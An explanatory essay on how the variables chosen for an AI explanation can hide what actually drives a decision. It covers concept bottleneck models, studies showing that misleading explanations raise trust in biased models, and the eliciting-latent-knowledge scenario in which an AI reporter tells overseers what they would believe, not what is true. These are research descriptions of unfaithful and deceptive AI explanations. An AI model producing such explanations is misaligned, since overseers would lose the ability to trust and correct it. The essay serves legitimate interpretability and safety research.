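# When an AI chooses the variables in which its own behavior is explained

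## How one decision can be explained in different variables

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples and work on long lists of numbers. People cannot read reasons directly from those numbers, so someone has to restate the system's behavior in terms they can use. For example, a bank's model may receive a loan application as a string of characters, but an applicant who asks why the bank rejected her expects to hear about income, debts or employment.

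The *vocabulary* of an explanation is the set of variables it uses. A variable is anything that can differ from case to case, such as age or having a steady job. One decision can usually be explained in several vocabularies, and often this does no harm. "The model approves formal writing" and "the model approves letters in full sentences without slang" may describe one habit at two levels of detail. It becomes a problem when two explanations fit nearly all of the model's observed behavior but differ on what would change its decision. In that case, an AI that chooses the vocabulary for explaining itself can give a coherent account that leaves out whatever drove the decision.

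### Fit and omitted factors

Let x be the whole input and f(x) the model's decision. A vocabulary is a map v from the input to the values of some named variables, v(x). An explanation is a rule g that takes only those values and returns a predicted decision, g(v(x)). Because v is applied first, g cannot use any information that v discards.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same separation between the model's inputs and the concepts of the explanation. It uses the symbol w for everything in the input that the named concepts do not capture. The concepts and w together are enough to rebuild the input, but w never appears in an explanation, so the explanation leaves out anything in w that the model relies on.

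The usual score for an explanation is its *fit*, which many researchers call fidelity:

fit = (number of sampled cases where g(v(x)) = f(x)) ÷ (number of sampled cases)

An *omitted factor* is something the explanation does not mention, even though changing it alone changes the decision. Finding one requires a *counterfactual test*, in which someone changes one or more features of an input and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Measuring fit, by contrast, requires only observation.

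An invented lender shows how far apart the two can be. The lender's model approves exactly those applicants who write formally. A thousand people apply:

| | Steady job | No steady job | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes formally | 450 | 50 | approve |
| Writes informally | 50 | 450 | reject |

Suppose the only variable in the vocabulary is whether the applicant has a steady job, and the rule is "approves applicants with steady jobs". This rule matches the model's decisions on the 450 formal writers with steady jobs and the 450 informal writers without them, which is 900 of 1,000 decisions, a fit of 90 percent. Every other rule in this vocabulary fits worse. Approving everyone or no one matches 500 decisions, and approving only people without steady jobs matches 100.

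The rule has a 90 percent fit, but it fails a counterfactual test. If we reverse every applicant's job status and leave the letters alone, the rule predicts that all 1,000 decisions will flip, but none does. If we instead rewrite every letter in the other style and leave job status alone, the rule predicts no change, but all 1,000 decisions flip. The rule is wrong about every one of these changes because it omits writing style.

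Among these applicants, jobs and writing go together, so one can stand in for the other in an explanation. This fails when the two no longer go together. If a rejected applicant takes the explanation as advice, finds a steady job and applies again in the same style, the model rejects him again. If a new branch opens in a town where all four combinations of job and writing are equally common, the fit of the same rule drops to 50 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

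A careful auditor can at least investigate the 100 mismatches. If all the formal writers had steady jobs and none of the others did, the fit would be 100 percent, and a sample of any size would contain no mismatches to investigate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that when incompatible explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Its example is an epidemic, where the same case count can result from many infections with a low detection rate or fewer infections with a higher one.

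Examining a model's internals may not settle which explanation of its behavior is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two sources of ambiguity. Researchers who watch only inputs and outputs will find several explanations for the same pattern. Researchers who intervene on the network's internal parts may find that several pathways are each enough to produce the behavior, in which case switching one off changes nothing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from a result by Méloux and colleagues that a given behavior need not have a unique explanation even by the standards of people who study network internals. Explaining a behavior from the internals therefore also involves someone's choices. Still, the lender case shows that anyone able to edit an application can sometimes resolve an ambiguity that an observer cannot.

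### Faithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually produced the behavior, and plausible if it satisfies the person who hears it. "Approves steady jobs," for example, is a very plausible lending rule. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with formalizing this distinction and stresses that testing for faithfulness requires systematic intervention, because a reader's impression can't establish it.

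In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how faithful a language model's explanations are. They change the value of each concept in a question, keep the rest of the question fixed, and record how much the model's distribution of answers changes. They quantify this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, averaged over the concept's alternative values. They also record how often the model's explanations give that concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two scores across concepts, so it is high when the concepts that affect the answers most are also the ones the explanations cite most often.

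Their opening example has the same structure as the lender's but uses a real model. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good traits, was more qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. In both versions, its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but not gender.

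*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a looser principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Whether an explanation meets this standard depends on which inputs count as related. The job rule predicts the lender's decision well for the next ordinary applicant but is useless for an applicant whose job alone has changed. The paper's test uses nearby counterfactuals, so in practice it comes close to what Matton and colleagues ask for, but a tester who defined "nearby" more loosely could accept the job rule as faithful.

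### Three ways a vocabulary can hide what matters

**Leaving a factor out.** The lender's explanation has no variable for writing style, so no rule in that vocabulary could reveal its effect. Such an omission can happen without bad intent. Bjøru and colleagues tested their framework on a model that sorts photographs of celebrities into young and old, using a data set labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They kept a handful of these as the vocabulary and left the others in the remainder. For people the model had classified as young, adding gray hair was enough to change the classification with probability 0.318, compared with 0.002 for adding glasses. The artificial gray-haired pictures were of poorer quality, which may account for part of the effect. An auditor who dropped hair color from the list because they thought it should not affect the classification would have missed this finding.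 Bjøru and colleagues warn against letting ideas about which concepts *should* guide a model shape the list, because the list may then hide unwanted behavior.

An explanation can give a familiar name to a variable that measures something else. Suppose the lender's engineers add an intermediate score called "financial stability", which a second model computes from the application, but the score actually tracks formal writing. The rule "approves high financial stability" now fits all 1,000 decisions. It also passes a counterfactual test if the tester changes the score directly, because raising the score does produce an approval. The mislabeling shows only when someone improves an applicant's actual finances and the score doesn't change. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then derive their answer from them, can have this problem with any concept on the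 list.

An accurate name can also mislead. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the philosopher Dong imagines a clinical trial in which patients with a medium level of total cholesterol are 20 percent less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high level. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can combine a lot of LDL with little HDL, or a medium amount of each, and these combinations affect the heart differently. The trial therefore does not clearly show what lowering total cholesterol does, even if the researchers make no statistical error.

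An explanation can mislead when a term changes meaning partway through, as in this defense of a rejection: "Reliable people repay their loans. This application is full of slips, so a reliable person did not write it. The model was right to refuse." "Reliable" means paying on time in the first sentence and writing carefully in the second. Either sentence might be acceptable on its own. In the notation above, two different maps share one name, so the evidence supports a rule about repayment but the conclusion applies it to spelling. Nobody can set up a counterfactual test until the speaker commits to one meaning, and a long argument has many places where the meaning can change.

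### Woodward on the choice of variables

Philosophers of science face the same problem with explanations that do not involve AI. On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation (2003), X causes Y if changing X through some intervention would change Y. The account starts from a list of variables, and different lists can lead to different conclusions about what causes what. Franklin-Hall (2014) argued in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that the account puts no effective constraints on that list, and so cannot support the common hunch that the fairly abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best available.

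Woodward took up variable choice as a problem in its own right in 2016. As Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, recounts, Woodward borrowed a remark from the physicist Herbert Callen, who observed that picking the variables looks innocuous but is often "the most crucial step in the solution". Woodward's approach is one of means and ends. Inquiries have goals, and a criterion for choosing variables is a good one if it serves the goal. For causal explanation Woodward recommends variables that meet these conditions, as far as possible:

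- There is a clear answer about what would happen if someone manipulated the variable.
- Manipulating it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- Someone could, in principle, manipulate it independently of the values of the others.
- The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition. Roughly, once the direct causes of a variable are fixed, it carries no further statistical information about anything except its own effects.
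- The causal relations among the variables come close to deterministic.
- Those relations stay stable when background conditions change.
- The resulting diagram of causes shows the dependencies that really exist.

Total cholesterol fails the requirement for unambiguous effects. The lender's "steady job" is a more instructive failure because it does fairly well on the early criteria. Everyone knows what a steady job is, and a person can gain or lose one without changing how they write. But it fails on stability, as the new branch showed, and on real dependencies, because it implies that employment affects approval when it doesn't. Writing style does well on all these criteria. People choose the goal of explaining the decision causally, but given that goal, the model's behavior determines which of the two variables serves it better.

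Rice accepts the criteria for causal modeling but objects that scientists build models for many other purposes. Rice also argues that a "tyranny of availability" limits the choice in practice, because researchers pick from the variables for which they happen to have measurements, data and workable techniques. They can then claim at most to have found the best of the available variables. The objection about scope matters little here, because a person who asks why a model refused a loan is asking a causal question. Availability matters a good deal, however. The explanations of the age model drew on the 40 labels that came with the celebrity photographs because those labels were already available.

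### How the choice of variables changed readers' trust

The criteria describe good variables but not how bad ones affect a reader. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) reports an early experiment on that effect. It concerned bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether an arrested defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The data were court records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features for each. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. Sixteen of the students reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the other 31 reported at least some familiarity. The students unanimously chose race and gender as the features to forbid. The features they most wanted the model to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

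The researchers then built a model that they expected these readers to dislike. It used race and gender and ignored the two features the readers wanted. The model was a short set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to people directly and check that they disliked it. They also generated three explanations of the model, also as if-then rules, and controlled which features each could contain. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

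| What the reader saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fit | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | absent | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row, and the instructions had warned all readers that the explanations were only correlational. With about ten people to a row, the difference between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance. The gap between those rows and the two that include race and gender is much harder to attribute to chance, and the students' written reasons are consistent with it. They looked for race and gender, and were reassured when they did not see them. These were law students, and judges might respond differently. The explanations' fits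 were within two percentage points of each other, so readers could not have used fit to identify the misleading ones.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can fit a model perfectly and still mislead. In their proof, two features always have equal values. The model relies on the forbidden one and the explanation relies on the permitted one, so the explanation matches the model on every case, as the job rule would if jobs and formal writing always coincided. A second theorem covers imperfect overlap. Roughly, a misleading explanation with high fit exists whenever the forbidden features can be reconstructed closely enough from the permitted ones and simple rules can express the result.

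The six remaining students could question the model through an interactive tool, which could show, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. A sample of six is weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because a reader who can choose which variables to ask about can find a factor that somebody else left out.

Adding more variables to an explanation does not by itself show which ones determined the decision. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed its decisions to 83 people recruited online. One group saw little beyond the candidate's profile and the decision, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts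 of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The extra material was correct but useless for judging whether the model was fair. The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups, and rated it more trustworthy than the first group did. None of the 83 people fully worked out the rule. Race and gender were on the screen, but they appeared among features that the model ignored, and nothing marked them as the two it used.

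Readers can do better when an explanation exposes the problem. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied how 818 non-experts responded to several common charts of which features drove a prediction. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias. That agrees with the law students who saw race and gender in the rules and refused. People seem to judge variables reasonably well when an explanation shows them clearly, but their trust is poor evidence about variables it doesn't show clearly.

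Proposals differ on who should choose the variables. In one view, people should choose them in advance and build the AI so that its decisions must pass through concepts they have named, as in concept bottleneck models. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report what it knows, lets the AI represent the world in any form but requires it to answer people's questions truthfully in their terms. Supporters of debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, want a rival AI to challenge any misleading term. A fourth view is that the explaining AI should choose the terms itself, because a list drawn up by people may omit what the model actually uses.

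## The view that people should fix the variables in advance

Supporters of this view rely mainly on the *concept bottleneck model*, which computes its answer only from concepts that people name before training. Researchers were already building face and animal recognizers this way in 2009, but networks that went straight from image to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and showed that it could compete with those networks.

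### From input to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues start with an ordinary network and resize one of its layers so that it has one unit per concept. Each training example needs an input, the correct answer and a human-supplied value for every concept. Training pushes each unit toward the value people gave for its concept. After training, the model predicts the concepts without human labels and passes its predictions to a second stage that produces the answer.

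In the notation used for the lender, a bottleneck model's first stage is v, its second is g, and its decision f(x) is g(v(x)). The rule g is part of the model, so its fit is 100 percent by design, whereas the job rule was an approximation of a model that worked differently.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee from 0 to 3, using two concepts that also run from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.6 × joint space narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

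For one X-ray, the first stage predicts 1 for narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the bone spur value to 0, and the grade drops to 0.6. She has corrected a mistake and also learned that the bone spur value accounted for two thirds of the grade.

An edit like this changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for swelling can still make the grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

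The two stages can learn in three ways:

- In independent training, the second stage learns from the human concept labels, although in use it will receive the first stage's predictions.
- In sequential training, the first stage learns to predict the concepts, and the second stage then learns from those predictions.
- In joint training, both stages learn at once. The training process minimizes the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

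The number λ sets how much the concept labels count in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has as many units as there are concepts.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds given the wrong species |
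|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. It did so slightly on birds, but joint training, which adjusts the model's concepts to help predict the answer, recovered most of the loss.

The researchers then simulated a radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Replacing two of the ten cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, independent training gave the best results, which makes sense because its second stage had learned from true values. But in a jointly trained X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse, because the model's units had drifted from the concepts they were supposed to represent.

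A bottleneck can also reduce a network's reliance on some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misclassified 48.2 percent. Naming the concepts in advance also worked better than looking for them afterward. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the bird attributes out of an ordinary network, about 9 percent of the readings were wrong, compared with 3 percent in the bottleneck models.

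Others have since built many variants. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for instance, compares several methods for human corrections. The structure has also spread beyond images. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues point out that developers now use it to control AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. A developer writes a fixed set of questions, a language model answers them, and a rule uses the answers to decide whether the agent may take its next step.

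### Why supporters think this settles the matter

Koh and colleagues describe the prediction as relying on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". If so, the problem of omitted factors seems to disappear. A lender whose second stage receives only income, debts and employment cannot reject anyone for using slang, because writing style never reaches the stage where the decision is made. An auditor can run a counterfactual test on each variable by editing it, and has no others to check.

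This argument assumes that the second stage receives only the listed values and that each value contains only the information its name implies. The way engineers connect the network can guarantee the first assumption but not the second, as the lender's "financial stability" score showed. Researchers call it *leakage* when a value contains information beyond what its name implies.

The view is most convincing when the list of variables more or less defines the right answer. Doctors grade arthritis by looking at bone spurs and joint space, so a model that uses these concepts uses the official criteria. Sudoku is an even clearer case, since a valid 9-by-9 board is defined as one that satisfies 27 rules. Skirzyński and colleagues showed several models pictures of completed boards, many with handwritten digits. The models could decline to judge a board, but had to be correct on 99 percent of the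 boards they did judge. Without human help, a standard bottleneck model that predicted whether each of the 27 rules was satisfied could judge 80 percent of the boards, while a network without concepts could judge only 3 percent. The researchers expect similar results in checking official documents, where many conditions must hold at once.

Creditworthiness has no such definition, and neither do most of the decisions people want explained. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list.

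### Who writes the list

Radiologists scored the concepts in the X-ray data. The bird labels were messier, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority's value. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. These labels record what a species usually looks like, even when a particular photograph shows something different.

Expert labels are expensive because annotating m concepts costs m times as much as annotating one. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks used the same collection of bird photographs. This is another clear example of Rice's "tyranny of availability."

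Many researchers now use other AI models to write the list of concepts and to decide which concepts are present in each example. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure for writing the list. For every class that the model must recognize, the researchers send an OpenAI language model three kinds of prompt, each twice, and collect the concepts it returns. They discard any concept longer than 30 characters and any that nearly duplicates one they have already kept. The language model proposes the variables, although people choose the prompts and the filters.

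For the second job, *label-free* bottlenecks use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and train their concept units to reproduce its scores. *Language-guided* bottlenecks label each concept as present or absent using Grounding DINO, a model that locates things in a picture from a written description.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested machine labeling separately from machine-written lists by giving every model the list that came with the data set and varying the source of the labels. The three tasks were to name a bird's species, to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from a photograph, and to say whether a computer-generated scene contained a red pill. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 1, and the concept score measures agreement with the data set's reference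 labels.

| Task | Source of concept labels | Answer score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Data set's own labels | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Birds | CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO (language-guided) | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Celebrities | Data set's own labels | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Celebrities | CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | Grounding DINO (language-guided) | 0.98 | 0.32 |
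| Scenes | Data set's own labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Scenes | Grounding DINO (language-guided) | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The label-free model classified birds almost as well as the model with the original labels, but its concepts were much less accurate. Its explanations often included features the birds do not have, which someone comparing only the two models' answers would miss.

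Machine labels can be good. Grounding DINO's labels for the birds were about 97 percent precise and covered about 90 percent of the attributes present. CLIP did much worse on the computer-generated scenes, perhaps because the scenes look unlike its training images. Debole and colleagues used fairly small labeling models, and larger ones may do better. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, suggest measuring each machine label's uncertainty and accounting for it during training.

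Debole and colleagues also got lower accuracy on birds than the original studies of these methods, which used machine-written lists of up to ten thousand concepts. They suspect that a very long list lets information about the answer through even when the concepts mean nothing. A longer list may therefore make a model more accurate without improving its explanations.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested machine-written lists, using pictures of invented robots. Each robot belongs to one of two types. The researchers wrote the rule that links body parts to types, so they knew which concepts mattered. They measured each bottleneck's accuracy before and after replacing all its uncertain concept predictions with the true values.

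| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Giving the last two models the true values of the concepts made them less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each predicted concept to yes or no, which left the model's answers about the concepts unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The decisions had depended on information leaked through the exact scores, which any correction removed. The researchers saw the same drop on two real data sets. This is a serious problem for the view, because letting a person correct a concept was one of the main reasons to build a bottleneck.

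### Incomplete lists and side channels

Even careful human annotators can miss a variable. In the robot experiment, the annotators' list came from a sample that contained only six of the ten kinds of robot foot. A robot's type depended on whether its feet were pointed or flat, but the list had a separate entry for each of the six kinds. In the test, 40 percent of the robots had one of the other four kinds. Every foot entry was false for these robots, so the model could not represent whether their feet were pointed. Correcting the values on the list could not add the missing variable. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified 77 percent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 percent of the rest. With the true concepts, the figures were 91 and 93 percent. An ordinary network that learned directly from the pictures classified 88 percent of all the robots correctly, about two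 points better than the fully corrected model.

People can also mistakenly remove a variable that matters. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined an expert who insists, with apparent good sense, that having knees must never count against one of the two types. In the true rule, knees did count against that type, so the constraint set their weight to zero. The model became slightly less accurate in training, but not by enough to raise suspicion. It became more accurate on new robots, because it had been bad at detecting knees. But correcting every concept now raised its accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, instead of about 8.

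The usual response to an incomplete list is to add a *side channel*, an extra route from the input to the answer that carries whatever the list leaves out. Koh and colleagues suggested this in 2020, but noted that a side channel can also carry information about the listed concepts, so changing one of them may leave part of its effect in place. Suppose the arthritis model has a side channel that adds 0.7 to the grade because of the same flaw in the image. The grade starts at 2.5, and when the radiologist sets bone spurs to 0, it falls only to 1.3. She cannot tell whether the side channel's 0.7 comes from the spur she has just ruled out or from something the list omits.

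Side channels recover some accuracy. One design in the robot experiment replaces each yes-or-no concept with a list of numbers, which leaves room for extra information. With the annotators' incomplete list of concepts, it classified about 85.8 percent of the robots correctly before any corrections, compared with 77.6 percent for the plain bottleneck. But neither this design nor two others that pass on extra information beat the ordinary network, even when the researchers corrected every concept. In the first design, the numbers contained the missing foot shape, since a separate classifier trained on the unfamiliar feet could identify it from them with 99 percent accuracy. The model itself had learned only from familiar feet and could not use it. A side channel therefore gives up the guarantee that made the bottleneck attractive, and the model may still not use the extra information well.

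### Concept bottleneck language models

Language models make incompleteness a much harder problem, because a text can be about anything. Early systems avoided this by sticking to narrow tasks. Sun and colleagues (2025), for example, used ChatGPT to define concepts for tasks such as sorting news into categories like sport and business. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which reviews this work, also describes a method by Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) that inserts a layer of concepts into a language model and sometimes selects them using an outside ontology.

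Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a more ambitious attempt. The model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a list of 33,732 named concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments.

People wrote very little of that list. According to the technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a language model attached short descriptive tags to 44 million passages of text, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near duplicates. They added their own short lists of roughly 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. Science makes up 38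 percent of the concepts because the training text contains a lot of it, not because anyone chose that share.

The researchers showed nine annotators the words most strongly associated with each concept in a sample of 100. The annotators found a recognizable concept in 55 percent of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fit the words, without knowing who had written the names. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The language model seems to be good at naming clusters of words, but some of the clusters may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

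Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* presents the design as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical report describes something looser. When the model chooses a word, the score of each candidate is a sum of three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts are variables that the model develops on its own in training. The remainder is whatever neither the named nor the unnamed concepts capture. Together, the two sets of concepts account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions, so the named concepts alone explain at most that much.

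The unnamed part contains variables that could matter in an explanation. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that it includes variables for British spelling, typographic errors and broken characters. A lender that rejected people for careless writing could be relying on a variable like these. People can find and name such a variable afterward, as Guide Labs did, but then they are no longer fixing the variables in advance.

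The loss in accuracy is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests, while six other open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 percent. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, which probably explains some of the difference. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found only small differences in how quickly they improved with more computing power. But these models all kept the side channels. When the researchers removed the remainder, so that every prediction had to pass through the named or unnamed concepts, performance dropped enough that they put it back.

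*Gated Concept Adapters*, published in November 2026, describes a network that learns its own concept variables at several layers instead of using a prewritten list. The network bases its predictions on summaries of these variables. An auditor can see which variables contributed to an answer but has to work out what they mean.

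## The view that the AI must answer in human terms

Supporters of eliciting latent knowledge want the AI to translate the variables it has learned into terms people already use. A lender taking this approach would let its model use more than income, debts and employment. It would ask the model whether writing style affected a decision, and it would need some reason to trust the answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, explains why that trust is hard to justify. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but does not show in its ordinary outputs. The paper's questions are about facts in the world, not the model's reasons, but an explanation often depends on such facts. For example, "I chose this plan because it keeps the diamond safe" is false if the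 model has calculated that the diamond will leave the building.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that nobody can work out how to operate them together, so an AI does it. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

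Some plans produce good footage even though the diamond is stolen. A plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap or the screen, so information about the theft must exist somewhere inside it. The owners could install more cameras, but a powerful enough search might find plans that get around those too.

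Christiano and colleagues would instead add a *reporter*, a part of the system trained to answer people's questions using the information in the predictor. If someone asks whether the diamond will still be in the room and the reporter answers "no", the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts the problem to simple questions with clear answers. A training method fails if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer when the model has the information to answer correctly. One researcher proposes a method, and another looks for any possible situation in which it would fail. A single counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

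### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use people's answers about scenarios they fully understand, and hope that it also answers harder questions honestly. At least two very different reporters would pass this training.

A *direct translator* answers according to what the model represents as true. Suppose the predictor stores what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of these descriptions is true.

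A *human simulator* answers as a human evaluator would, making the same mistakes. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Let z be the predictor's internal state and o(z) the part of it that people can see, namely the footage and the actions. The direct translator computes some function T(z), and the human simulator computes H(o(z)). For the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", they give these answers:

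| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph of the room | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake video | yes | no | yes |

People can label only the first three scenarios reliably. In these, T(z) = H(o(z)), so both reporters make the same number of errors, and training that only reduces errors doesn't favor either. If someone mislabels the fourth scenario, the human simulator scores better because it repeats the mistake. The lender's job rule had the same problem, because steady jobs and formal writing went together in every training case, just as what is true and what a person would believe do here.

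Better labels help up to a point. A person who planned the tampering could label the result accurately, because they would know which software flaw they had exploited. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would miss some of these cases, but one that imitated an ideal observer, who checks every flaw people know about, would get them all right. It would still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person had discovered.

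AI assistants could teach people more science, which would let them label more cases. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. If so, the predictor could still know things its evaluators don't, even when assistants help them.

### What ontology mismatch adds

An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties that a person or a model uses to represent the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the model's internal variables do not correspond neatly to human ones. A predictor might track atoms while its owners talk about diamonds and robbers, or it might predict events using sociological principles that do not refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the model's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than human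 ones and may have no short description.

A mismatch makes direct translation harder without making human simulation any harder. A direct translator working with atoms has to recognize a diamond and a room among them before it can say whether the diamond is in the room. The human simulator still needs only the footage and a model of how people think.

A mismatch can also make a true answer inadequate. Total cholesterol includes both harmful LDL and protective HDL. Suppose a medical model tracks the two separately, and a doctor asks only whether a treatment will change the total. If the treatment raises LDL and lowers HDL by the same amount, "no" may be correct in the doctor's terms, but it leaves out the changes that matter to the patient.

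### Penalties and their counterexamples

If developers cannot tell the two reporters apart by their answers alone, they could penalize some other feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only the link between each human concept and the predictor's variables.

Christiano and colleagues reply that these links can take more numbers to describe as the predictor grows. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 million numbers to describe. The penalty favors the direct translator if translation takes 1 million, but it favors the human simulator if a larger predictor raises that figure to 100 million.

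Another idea is to penalize a reporter for relying on later steps in the predictor's computation. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last.

In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer before the direct translator does.

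In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in payouts. Several proposals started from pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator, unlike a direct translator, gives the same answer in both, so these proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

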